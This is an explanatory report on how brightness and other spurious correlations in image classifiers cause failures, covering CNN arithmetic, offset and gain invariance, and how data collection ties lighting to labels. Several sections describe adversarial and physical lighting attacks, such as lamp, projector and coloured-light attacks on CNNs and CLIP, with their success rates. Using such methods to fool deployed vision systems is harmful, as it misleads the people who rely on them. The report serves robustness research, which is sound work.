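# Brightness and other spurious correlations in image classifiers, and the adversarial vulnerability they cause

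## Pixels, convolutional networks and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect many photographs, label each one correctly, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't require the program to use the object's shape. If the photographs of one class happen to be brighter than those of another, brightness also predicts the label. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation, and a learned rule that relies on it a shortcut. Brightness is an important example because it is easy to change, for instance with a lamp.

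### Pixel values

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one number in a greyscale image, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and three numbers in a colour image, for red, green and blue. Many programs first divide these numbers by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 benchmark dataset, is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and this list is the classifier's only input.

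Each of these numbers depends both on the surface in front of the camera and on the light that falls on it. Wang, He and Yuan (2025), in *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors*, write the relation for matte surfaces as a product, pixel by pixel:

image = reflectance × shading

Reflectance is a property of the material and stays the same when the light changes, while shading depends on the lighting and the geometry of the scene. A pale wall with a reflectance of 0.8 under a dim light of 0.25 gives a pixel value of 0.2. A dark wall with a reflectance of 0.25 under a stronger light of 0.8 also gives 0.2. Infinitely many pairs of reflectance and shading fit any image, so a pixel value alone does not determine the reflectance. A program that tries to separate the two has to make assumptions about how surfaces and lights usually behave.

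Those assumptions sometimes fail. *Physics-based Shading Reconstruction for Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2020) gives the example of a shadow's edge, which causes a strong jump in intensity that a program may mistake for a change of material. Wang and colleagues compared methods designed only to separate reflectance from shading, using 5,230 photographs in which people had judged the reflectance of surfaces. The lowest weighted rate of disagreement with these judgments that they report is 10.8 per cent. An ordinary classifier is trained only to predict the right label, without being taught to separate reflectance from shading.

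### From pixels to a label

Research on brightness and adversarial examples deals mostly with convolutional neural networks (CNNs). According to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and a different design, the transformer, has taken over much of the field since 2021.

A CNN uses filters, which are small blocks of numbers, called weights, that the network lays over one patch of the image at a time. In the lecture's example, the filter measures 5 by 5 pixels and extends through all three colours, so it covers 75 numbers. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the 75 products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. This sliding calculation is called a convolution. On a 32-by-32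 image, each filter produces a 28-by-28 grid of numbers called an activation map, so six filters produce six maps. The values in a map are high wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the filter.

For example, a filter might have two weights, −1 and +1, and a bias of −0.1. When a dark pixel of 0.2 has a bright pixel of 0.8 to its right, the filter outputs −0.2 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.5. With the pixels swapped, it outputs −0.8 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.7. The filter crudely detects edges that run from dark on the left to light on the right.

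The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the toy case, 0.5 stays 0.5 and −0.7 becomes 0. Without a step like this, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels. Many networks then apply pooling, which shrinks each map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. Pooling makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

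Further filters then take these maps as input, and the process repeats. Li and colleagues explain that filters in the first layer often come to detect oriented edges and contrasting colours, while deeper ones tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters. Finally, fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, combine the results into one score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. If an image gets 2.1 for "cat", 1.9 for "dog" and −3.0 for "truck", the answer is "cat", but a change to the image that raises the "dog" logit by 0.3 without affecting the others makes it "dog".

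During training, a single number called the loss measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight and bias would affect the loss. Gradient descent then changes all the weights and biases slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over many batches of images.

The notes to Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a tiny change in any pixel or weight would change each score. Training uses these calculations to adjust the weights, and an attacker can use the same method to adjust the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

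### Adversarial examples and distribution shift

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it while a person still sees the original object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, the CNN that had set off the boom in 2012, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps. After such alterations, the network labelled pictures it had previously classified correctly as "ostrich".

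Random changes do far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.058 to make a small, non-convolutional network misclassify every handwritten digit in its training set. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of the images. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change, that is, on which pixels go up and which go down. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) call adversarial changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

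Such changes exist even for untrained networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied CNNs with random weights that sort inputs into two classes. They proved that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, one step of gradient descent on the input changes the predicted class. For typical inputs, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-sized image, that is about 1/55 of the image's length, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though they conjecture that the result extends to it. A random network hasn't learned any misleading cues from training data, so at least some adversarial examples need another explanation.

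Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, as when a classifier trained on daylight photographs is used at dusk. Unlike in an adversarial attack, nobody has chosen the change to make the classifier fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, scores the two differently. Under attack, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right for every change within an allowed set. Nobody can check every change, so the benchmark runs several strong attacks and counts the images the classifier still gets right. For "common corruptions", which imitate natural damage, it averages accuracy over many types and severities.

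The same brightening of a photograph can therefore be distribution shift, if the sun came out, or an adversarial example, if somebody tried many lighting conditions and kept the one that made the model fail. A model that is accurate on average across ordinary conditions may still fail in the worst of them.

### How large is a change?

To compare attacks, researchers need to measure how much an image has changed, and they usually use the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes.

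Suppose an image has four greyscale pixels with the values 100, 120, 90 and 200, and a perturbation changes them to 103, 120, 86 and 200. The changes are +3, 0, −4 and 0. Their L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 4, and their L2 norm is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 0) = 5. When pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, these norms become 4/255, about 0.016, and 5/255, about 0.020.

A small-norm attack must keep its change under a fixed cap in such a norm. The caps in *RobustBench* are typical of the field: 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR images, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These caps are meant to be small enough that the true label never changes, so any change in the model's answer is a mistake.

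The two caps limit brightness changes differently. Raising every number in a CIFAR image by 8 steps produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 8/255, just within the cap. Its L2 norm is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the cap of 0.5. An L2 attacker can brighten the whole image evenly by only about 2.3 steps, but can change a single number by 127. Both caps exclude the change in brightness when a cloud passes, which can easily move pixel values by 50 steps or more.

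Researchers disagree about whether the customary caps are realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the benchmark's attacked images and detection appears to get easier as resolution rises. Croce and colleagues themselves call resistance to small-norm changes necessary but not sufficient. A model that passes the test may still fail on a large change that leaves the object recognisable.

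### Small-norm attacks and light attacks

Light attacks make large changes of that sort. They alter brightness, colour, shadow or illumination, often visibly, on the assumption that people will still see the same object in a different light. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that changes only lightness. It converts the image to a format that stores lightness separately from colour, divides the lightness scale into 64 segments, and searches for a new curve over those segments that makes the classifier fail. On ImageNet photographs, it succeeded against ResNet50, a standard CNN, in 97.5 per cent of cases, compared with 92.9 per cent for a small-norm attack with a cap of 2/255. The lightness attack changed the images far more, scoring 0.124 on a common measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.005 for the small-norm attack.

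Changes in lighting are also easier to reproduce in the physical world than small-norm changes. A small-norm change may alter pixel values by only fractions of a step, which are lost when the values are rounded to whole numbers to save the image, and it is hard to reproduce with paint or stickers. Huang and colleagues photographed 50 real objects, computed a simplified version of their attack for each, arranged lamps to imitate the result, and photographed the objects again. The new photographs misled the classifier in 80 per cent of cases.

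Other light attacks use a projector, which lets an attacker deceive a classifier without touching the object (*CAPAA*, 2025). The attacker controls the pixels only indirectly. *VIPA* (2026) describes how the projected pattern mixes with the scene and a camera at some viewpoint records the mixture, which the classifier receives. A pattern tuned to one classifier often fails on another.

Some light attacks involve no search on the model. Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, fixed twelve brightness masks in advance and added them to test images at a range of strengths. One mask brightens the bottom right corner by up to 20 steps at its weakest positive setting, which is two and a half times the usual L-infinity cap. Applying fixed masks is closer to simulating a distribution shift than to a worst-case attack, although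 trying all the masks and keeping the most damaging one is a crude search.

Optimizing a light pattern for each photograph can make an attack much more effective. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, tested four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 300 photographs. An earlier attack that imitates natural light spots lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In the new attack, a search program chose the position, size, colour and angles of a half-transparent triangle of coloured light for each photograph, which lowered accuracy by 62 to 82 points. These figures come from digital edits, though a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a cut-out template can produce such a triangle. The image encoders in these CLIP models are transformers, so the weakness is not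 limited to CNNs.

None of these results establishes why the classifiers fail. A search over lighting can exploit anything that lighting affects, including the contrast of an edge or the visibility of a texture, so a model may fail even if brightness never predicted a label in its training data. This report examines the narrower claim that if a classifier has learned to use lighting as evidence for a label, someone can change the predicted label by changing the lighting.

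## How a change of brightness passes through a convolutional network

A classifier can use lighting as evidence for a label only if the lighting affects the logits, which depends on the arithmetic of each layer. Offset and gain are the easiest changes to follow. An offset adds the same number to every pixel value, roughly as stray light in a lens does. A gain multiplies every pixel value by the same positive number. Gain is the better model of a stronger lamp, because doubling the light doubles the product of reflectance and shading at every point.

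### One filter

For a filter with weights w and bias c over a patch of pixels x, write the response as w·x + c, where w·x is the sum of the products. An offset b changes the first part to

w·(x + b) = w·x + b × (sum of the weights)

and a gain a changes it to

w·(ax) = a × (w·x)

Cotogni and Cusano (2022) derive the offset rule for a complete convolutional layer in *Offset equivariant networks and their applications*. If the weights sum to zero, an offset has no effect on the response. Otherwise, the response changes in proportion to the offset. A gain scales every nonzero value of w·x, whatever the weights sum to.

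For a row of three greyscale pixels with the values 50, 80 and 120, the table gives the output of an edge filter, of the same filter with a bias of −60 and a ReLU, and of a filter that computes a weighted average.

| Patch | Filter (−1, 0, 1) | Same filter, bias −60, then ReLU | Filter (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (50, 80, 120) | 70 | 10 | 86 |
| Offset of 30: (80, 110, 150) | 70 | 10 | 116 |
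| Gain of ½: (25, 40, 60) | 35 | 0 | 43 |

The weights of the edge filter sum to zero, so adding 30 to every pixel leaves its response at 70. The weights of the averaging filter sum to 1, so its response rises by 30. Halving the light halves the edge filter's response to 35. If the filter has a bias of −60, this change in gain removes the edge from the map, because 35 − 60 = −25, which ReLU replaces with 0.

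For colour images, the sum includes the weights for all three colours. The weights of a filter that subtracts blue from red can sum to zero, so an equal offset in every colour cancels. The filter can still respond to an offset that affects red more than blue. A filter cancels separate offsets in each colour only if its weights sum to zero within each colour.

If the weights of every first-layer filter sum to zero, adding the same value to every pixel doesn't change the first layer's maps, or any later layer, apart from effects at the image's borders. A single filter whose weights have a nonzero sum is enough to let the change in brightness through.

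### Gain in a network without biases

The gain rule extends to a whole network if the network has no biases (additive constants). Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, prove that a ReLU network f of this kind satisfies f(ax) = a·f(x) for every positive gain a. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a value's sign, so ReLU zeroes the same values as before, and each layer's output is multiplied by a. Their networks remove noise from photographs, and they dropped the biases so that the networks would work at noise levels absent from training. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the same design to a more recent type of CNN.

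In a bias-free classifier, scaling the brightness of an image multiplies the logits by the same factor. Halving the light would turn the earlier example's logits of 2.1, 1.9 and −3.0 into 1.05, 0.95 and −1.5. The network would still predict "cat", but its confidence, calculated with softmax, the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities, would fall from 55 to 50 per cent.

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, tested this on image classifiers by multiplying all test images by factors from 1 down to 0.0001. A ResNet50 without biases classified 73.82 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly at every factor. An ordinary ResNet50 classified 75.37 per cent correctly at full brightness, but 66.72 per cent at a factor of 0.25, 47.27 per cent at 0.1 and 0.10 per cent at 0.001. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a program that gave every photograph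 the same label would also score 0.10 per cent. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because as an image approaches black, its logits approach those that the biases alone produce, which are the same for every photograph.

The figure stays at 73.82 per cent partly because the experiment kept fractional pixel values. Multiplying by 0.0001 turns a white pixel of 255 into 0.0255. An ordinary image file would round this and every other pixel in the picture to zero, so the result can't hold for images stored that way.

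Preparing the image can also undo the guarantee. Many programs subtract a fixed average m from each pixel value and divide by a fixed number s before the network starts. After a gain a, the network's input is then

(ax − m)/s = a·(x − m)/s + (a − 1)·m/s

The second term is an offset. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.25, a pixel of 0.8 enters the network as 1.2, but at half the light it enters as −0.4. Removing the network's biases does not protect it against that change. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) notes that pixels with the same value in every image also act as a bias. A white frame that software adds to each photograph would do this, because it stays white when the light in the scene falls.

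A network without biases always gives the same label to two inputs that differ only by a positive scaling factor, so it can't learn to distinguish a dim picture from a brighter copy. Geng and colleagues argue that object recognition doesn't need this ability, since a dimmer picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

### Batch normalisation and standardising each image

Most modern CNNs, including the standard ResNet design, contain batch normalisation. For each activation map, it takes a response z and computes

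γ × (z − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned numbers. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses over the current batch of images. When the network is in use, it normally takes fixed values of μ and σ saved from training.

With fixed values, batch normalisation multiplies by one number and adds another, which is equivalent to rescaling the filter and changing its bias. It can't cancel the brightness of an individual image. Suppose μ = 80, σ = 20, γ = 1 and β = 0. The averaging filter's response of 86 becomes 0.3, its response of 116 after the offset becomes 1.8, and its response of 43 at half the light becomes −1.85. The gain rule fails even though β is zero, because subtracting μ has the same effect as adding a bias. Geng and colleagues therefore had to remove or replace batch normalisation in their bias-free networks.

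By contrast, recomputing μ and σ on each test batch removes much of the change when all the images in the batch are darker than the training images. An image that is brighter than the others in its batch still differs from them after normalization. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, found that recomputing the statistics in this way significantly improved a daytime-trained classifier's accuracy on night photographs. They add that the method needs large batches with a balanced mix of classes.

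Standardising each image separately does cancel uniform offset and gain. The program subtracts the image's own mean from every pixel value and divides by the image's own standard deviation. If every value x becomes ax + b, the mean m becomes am + b and the standard deviation s becomes as, so

((ax + b) − (am + b))/(as) = (x − m)/s

The three pixels 50, 80 and 120, treated as a whole image, have a mean of 83.3 and a standard deviation of 28.7, so their standardised values are −1.16, −0.12 and 1.28. Halving the pixel values and then adding 30 gives 55, 70 and 90, which standardise to the same three numbers.

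Every classifier that is exactly invariant to gain and offset is equivalent to one that standardises its input first. Standardising an image applies a gain and an offset, so an invariant classifier must give the image and its standardised version the same scores. Conversely, any classifier that depends only on the standardised image is invariant. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) proves a similar result for functions that turn one image into another and pass gain and offset on unchanged, so that f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b. Every such function is equivalent to standardising the image, applying some function to the result, and restoring the original mean and standard deviation.

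Constant images are an exception because their standard deviation is zero. Saied and Fleuret map them all to zero, so plain black and plain white images become identical. In practice, they add 0.00001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by very small numbers, which makes the invariance slightly inexact for nearly uniform images. Using one mean and standard deviation for the whole image cancels an offset and gain common to all colours, while using separate statistics for red, green and blue also cancels a uniform tint.

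### Passing an offset through unchanged

A network can also pass an offset through without changing its prediction, provided every logit rises by the same amount. *Normalization-Equivariant Neural Networks with Application to Image Denoising*, by Herbreteau, Moebel and Kervrann, describes image restoration networks with this property. The weights of each filter must sum to 1, so that an offset of 30 in the input becomes an offset of 30 in the output.

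ReLU does not always pass on the full offset. It turns a response of −20 into 0. An offset of 30 raises that response to 10, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output rises by only 10. Herbreteau and colleagues prove that no nonlinear function of a single number can pass on both offset and gain. They replace ReLU with a function that sorts two numbers, putting the smaller one first. It turns (5, −3) into (−3, 5). With an offset of 30, it turns (35, 27) into (27, 35), so both outputs rise by the full 30. Sorting also gives the network the nonlinearity it needs.

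Cotogni and Cusano adapted whole ResNet classifiers to handle offset in a similar way. They also had to change the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, because adding two signals that each have an offset of 30 gives a signal with an offset of 60. Their networks first take the logarithm of the pixel values. Since log(ax) = log a + log x, a gain of a in the light becomes an offset of log a, so a network that handles offset also handles gain.

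The tests used simulated coloured light, which multiplies red, green and blue by different amounts, so the results don't isolate brightness. The adapted networks had never trained on altered light. Under a strongly coloured light, the error rate of an ordinary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.67 to 29.0 per cent, while the adapted network's rose from 8.88 to 9.29 per cent. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50's error rate rose from 24.59 to 31.17 per cent and the adapted one's from 24.85 to 25.71 per cent.

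### What the borders reveal

Many networks use zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros to stop the maps from shrinking at each convolution. These zeros don't change when the image gets brighter, so they give the network a fixed black reference.

Suppose the row 50, 80, 120 is padded with a zero on its left. The edge filter (−1, 0, 1) then covers 0, 50 and 80 at the border, and its response is 80. After an offset of 30, it covers 0, 80 and 110, and its response is 110. The filter's weights sum to zero, but the offset doesn't change the padding under one of them. On a uniformly grey image of value v, the same filter gives 0 in the interior and v, the exact brightness, at the left border. Cotogni and Cusano therefore pad with values from the image itself, for instance by repeating the outermost pixels, as do Herbreteau and colleagues.

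Zero padding doesn't interfere with gain, because zero times any number is zero. It also doesn't reveal a uniform offset that standardising removed before the first layer.

Trained networks use their borders. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) traces CNNs' information about absolute position to zero padding. A small network trained to predict position could extract little from images without padding, and did better with zero padding. In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), the signal from the border spread over the whole image as it moved through the layers, and pictures placed on a black canvas provided more position information than those on a white or average-coloured one. These experiments show that a border signal can reach the deep layers, but because they measured position, they don't show how often networks use that signal to read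 brightness.

### Uneven light, gamma and clipping

Real lighting rarely changes every pixel by the same factor. Shading multiplies reflectance by a gain that varies across the image. Where the gain varies slowly, it is almost constant within a small patch, so the gain rule holds approximately there, but the rule fails at the edge of a shadow. A plain wall with pixel values 160, 160, 160 gives an edge response of 0. If a shadow halves the light on the first pixel, the values become 80, 160, 160 and the response is 80, more than the 70 from the real edge in the earlier example.

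Standardising the whole image can't remove a shadow that covers only part of it. Suppose an image has the values 50, 80, 50, 80, and a shadow halves the first two, giving 25, 40, 50, 80. No single offset and gain can convert one image into the other, because they would have to turn 50 into 25 in one place and leave it at 50 in another.

Standardising an image can spread a local change in brightness to other pixels. An image with pixel values 50, 80, 120 and 150 has a mean of 100, and standardising turns the 120 into 0.53. If a lamp raises only the last pixel, to 250, the mean rises to 125 and the 120 becomes −0.07, although that pixel's own brightness hasn't changed.

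Some designs work with local ratios instead. Halving pixel values of 50 and 120 leaves their ratio at 2.4. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference, which a filter whose weights sum to zero can compute. To detect objects in dark photographs, *You Only Look Around* (2024) uses trainable filters whose weights must average zero to obtain features unaffected by illumination. One version of CIConv, a colour-invariant first layer by Lengyel and colleagues, divides each edge by the local intensity. Ratios cancel brightness scaling that varies slowly across the image, but a sharp shadow still changes the ratio between neighbouring pixels on either side of its edge.

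Cameras and image editors also apply gamma, a curve that scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and raises them to some power. Squaring 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, for example, gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64. The gaps between neighbouring values change from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.12 and 0.48, so the second gap goes from twice the first to four times the first. Offset and gain preserve the ratio between gaps, so no linear correction can undo gamma. The inverse curve can, if the exponent is known. Cotogni and Cusano invert the standard curve of digital photographs before they simulate a new light.

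Pixel values cannot exceed 255, so a large increase in brightness clips them and permanently destroys information. Adding 150 to 50, 80 and 120 gives 200, 230 and 255, and the edge response falls from 70 to 55. Adding 200 instead gives 250, 255 and 255, and the response falls to 5. A filter whose weights sum to zero is therefore unaffected by an offset only if no pixel is clipped. The same problem arises in sound recording. *Equivariance-based self-supervised learning for audio signal recovery from clipped measurements* (2024) uses a bias-free network that obeys the gain rule exactly, but the network and a clipping recorder together do not.

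### Vision transformers

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and multiplies each patch by learned weights. This is a convolution whose filter moves by its own width at each step, so offset and gain affect its output as they do in any other convolution.

A transformer's later layers differ from a CNN's because they use self-attention, which computes each patch's new features as a weighted average over many patches. The weights come from passing products of features through softmax. Doubling all the features quadruples these products, and softmax then concentrates the average on fewer patches. Layer normalisation, which standardises the features of each patch, can cancel a pure gain. But transformers usually add learned codes for the position of each patch, and these act like biases because they stay the same size when the light changes. Herbreteau and colleagues conclude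 that transformers with self-attention don't obey the gain rule even without biases. Standardising the image first works for transformers as it does for CNNs, because it removes offset and gain before the image enters the network.

Experiments comparing transformers with CNNs reveal little about brightness in particular. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), many early claims that transformers are more robust came from comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs. In a fairer comparison from 2021, summarised in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues matched a transformer and a ResNet-50 in size and training. The transformer's advantage against adversarial attacks disappeared, but it still did better on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with many kinds of artificial damage. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language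 Models* (2025) likewise finds that CLIP models with transformer encoders withstand image damage better than those with ResNet encoders trained on the same data. Both results average over many kinds of damage, so a transformer could do better overall but no better when brightness changes.

An all-black image tests more directly whether a network has built-in preferences for certain classes. Geng and colleagues found that a vision transformer strongly favoured some classes on such an image, and that EfficientNet, a CNN, did so less strongly.

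### Possible and actual dependence

An ordinary CNN can easily compute the brightness of a photograph. A 5-by-5 colour filter with all 75 weights equal to 1/75 outputs the average value of each patch. ReLU leaves these positive values unchanged, and averaging them over the map gives roughly the mean brightness of the image. If the final layer multiplies that mean by 2 and subtracts 1 to get the logit for "cat", an image with a mean of 0.4 scores −0.2 and one with a mean of 0.7 scores 0.4. The architecture therefore allows a logit to depend on brightness, but the weights, which come from data and training, determine whether it does in a given network.

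Some trained networks respond to both offset and gain. Herbreteau and colleagues gave DnCNN, a widely used denoising CNN, the same microscope image rescaled to different ranges between 0 and 1, and compared each result with a clean version. With the range 0.08–0.12, the quality of the result was 31.47 decibels (higher is better). Shifting the range to 0.48–0.52, a pure offset, raised the quality to 35.22 decibels, and multiplying the original range by eight, a pure gain, raised it to 37.93.

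In classifiers, the effect varies widely. When Geng and colleagues cut the light to a quarter, ordinary networks lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy on MNIST handwritten digits, 9 on ImageNet and 48 on CIFAR-100. The networks differed as well as the datasets, so we can't tell from these results what caused the variation. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gomez-Villa and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying only the training task. They trained the same four-hidden-layer architecture to remove noise, to remove blur, or to do both, and tested it on five brightness illusions, in which the surroundings of a grey patch change how bright it looks to people. The output of the network trained on both tasks shifted in the same direction as human perception on all five illusions. The deblurring network failed to do this on one illusion and the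 denoising network on two.

Training can also reduce a network's dependence on brightness, even when its architecture permits that dependence. When Geng and colleagues added dimmed copies to the training images, ordinary networks performed about as well as bias-free ones at brightness factors between 0.25 and 0.01, but the ordinary networks still failed at 0.001.

A network can be sensitive to brightness without using it as a shortcut to predict the class. Lengyel and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on computer-generated objects under one standard light and then darkened the test images. The average activations shifted in every layer they examined, and accuracy fell quickly as the lighting moved away from that of the training set. All ten classes had appeared under the same light, so the network had not learned to associate darkness with any particular class. To learn that, it would need training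 images in which brightness and class are correlated.

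## How data collection ties brightness to labels

Brightness and class can become correlated without anyone intending it. If a developer gathers 500 photographs of dogs, mostly taken on walks in the park, and 500 of cats, mostly taken in living rooms, the dog photographs will probably be brighter on average.

| | Bright light | Dim light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Cats | 100 | 400 | 500 |

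A rule that labels every bright picture "dog" and every dim one "cat" gets 80 per cent of the 1,000 right without using the animal's shape. An ordinary test, on a random fifth of the photographs set aside before training, wouldn't expose the rule. It would score about 80 per cent on those too, because they come from the same parks and living rooms. But if an animal shelter then uses the program in a room where the same weak lamp lights every animal, every picture is dim and the rule labels them all "cat". If half the animals are dogs, it is right only 50 per cent of the time.

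Cramér's V is a common measure of such links. It runs from 0, for no association between two sets of categories, to 1 for the strongest possible. To calculate it, one compares the table with the counts to expect if light and species were unrelated, which here would be 250 in each of the four cells. Every actual count differs from 250 by 150. Chi-squared, the sum of the squared differences divided by the expected counts, is therefore

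χ² = 4 × 150²/250 = 360

and Cramér's V is

V = √(χ²/(n × (k − 1))) = √(360/1,000) = 0.6

where n is the number of photographs and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. When two classes are the same size and half of all the pictures are bright, as here, the best rule that uses only brightness has an accuracy of (1 + V)/2. A V of 0.1 would give 55 per cent.

### What makes a correlation spurious

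In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, meaning that changing one quantity wouldn't change the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Tide height and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because the moon's phase affects both. Shining a lamp on the beach won't raise the tide, so the correlation is spurious in this sense, but it is stable and could help someone predict the tides.

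Machine-learning researchers seldom define "spurious" in terms of causality. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 (4 per cent) that did. In 104 papers (36 per cent), a correlation was spurious if the property was irrelevant to the task. In 126 (44 per cent), it was spurious if it failed to generalise to new data. The term also covered correlations that a person wouldn't use (53 papers) or that cause social harm (80 papers). A paper could fall into several groups.

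The correlation between brightness and species in the dog and cat photos is spurious under both of the most common definitions, relevance and generalisation. Brightness is irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog, and the correlation doesn't hold in the shelter. Each definition has problems in other cases.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the dataset's labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench. Only the fish is relevant, because ImageNet has a class for "tench" but none for "angler" or "person". If it had a "person" class, the man's face would be relevant too. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) defines spurious correlations as features that correlate with the target but have "no semantic meaning", which leaves the developer to decide which features are meaningful.

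Whether a correlation generalises depends on which new images are considered. No rule works on every possible collection, because somebody could always assemble one in which even the animal's shape misleads. If a correlation had to hold in every collection, all correlations would be spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation more formally, as the association between an image's class label y and a spurious attribute a that does not predict y. But brightness does predict the label in the dog and cat photographs, so the definition makes sense only if "does not predict" refers to some wider set of images, which someone still has to choose.

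Snow makes a picture bright, and it often appears in photographs of wolves. It is irrelevant to whether the animal is a wolf. If photographers everywhere prefer to picture wolves in snow, however, the link may hold in one collection after another, so the generalisation test would pass it until somebody photographs a dog in the snow. If the label is "ski slope" instead of "wolf", snow is part of what makes the label correct. (The well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow was no accident. As *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out, its developers trained a bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice the flaw.)

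The two definitions also differ on night photographs. Darkness is irrelevant to the label "owl", but many owls are active at night, so the correlation could hold in most places where people would use the classifier. Darkness is almost what the label "night street" means, but a long exposure can make a night street look bright, and the wrong camera settings can make a photograph taken at noon dark.

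Whether darkness in a photo of a skin lesion is relevant to the diagnosis depends on what caused it. Doctors treat unusually dark or uneven colour in a mole as one warning sign of melanoma, so dark pigment is a core feature, an image property that helps make the label correct. But a paler mole under a weak lamp can produce the same pixel values, as the pale and dark walls did in the earlier example, and that darkness has nothing to do with disease. An ink mark that a surgeon drew next to the mole before taking the picture may also predict melanoma in that surgeon's clinic, but it is not part of the disease.

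X-rays present the same difficulty. Dense tissue absorbs more radiation and appears paler, so pale patches in the lungs can be a sign of pneumonia, but a different machine setting can also make the whole image paler. A developer who removed every difference in brightness would remove evidence of the disease along with the shortcut.

For questions about lighting, the most useful definition of a spurious correlation is a link between an image property and the label that holds in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label correct, and so may fail elsewhere. The link doesn't have to have failed already, because an attacker with a lamp can break a link between light and species that has held in every existing collection. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious correlation. A non-robust feature, by contrast, is a property that a small-norm attack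 can reverse, whether or not it is relevant to the label.

### How collection creates the link

Location is perhaps the most obvious way that data collection ties brightness to labels. Bell and Wang cite the familiar example of a classifier that mistakes a cow on a yellow background for a camel, because photographers find cows on pastures and camels in deserts. Sand and grass reflect different amounts of light, so the backgrounds also differ in brightness. Season and time of day have a similar effect. If a team photographs one species in June and another in December, or one machine part in the morning and another after lunch, each label also corresponds to a particular date or hour, and often to different light.

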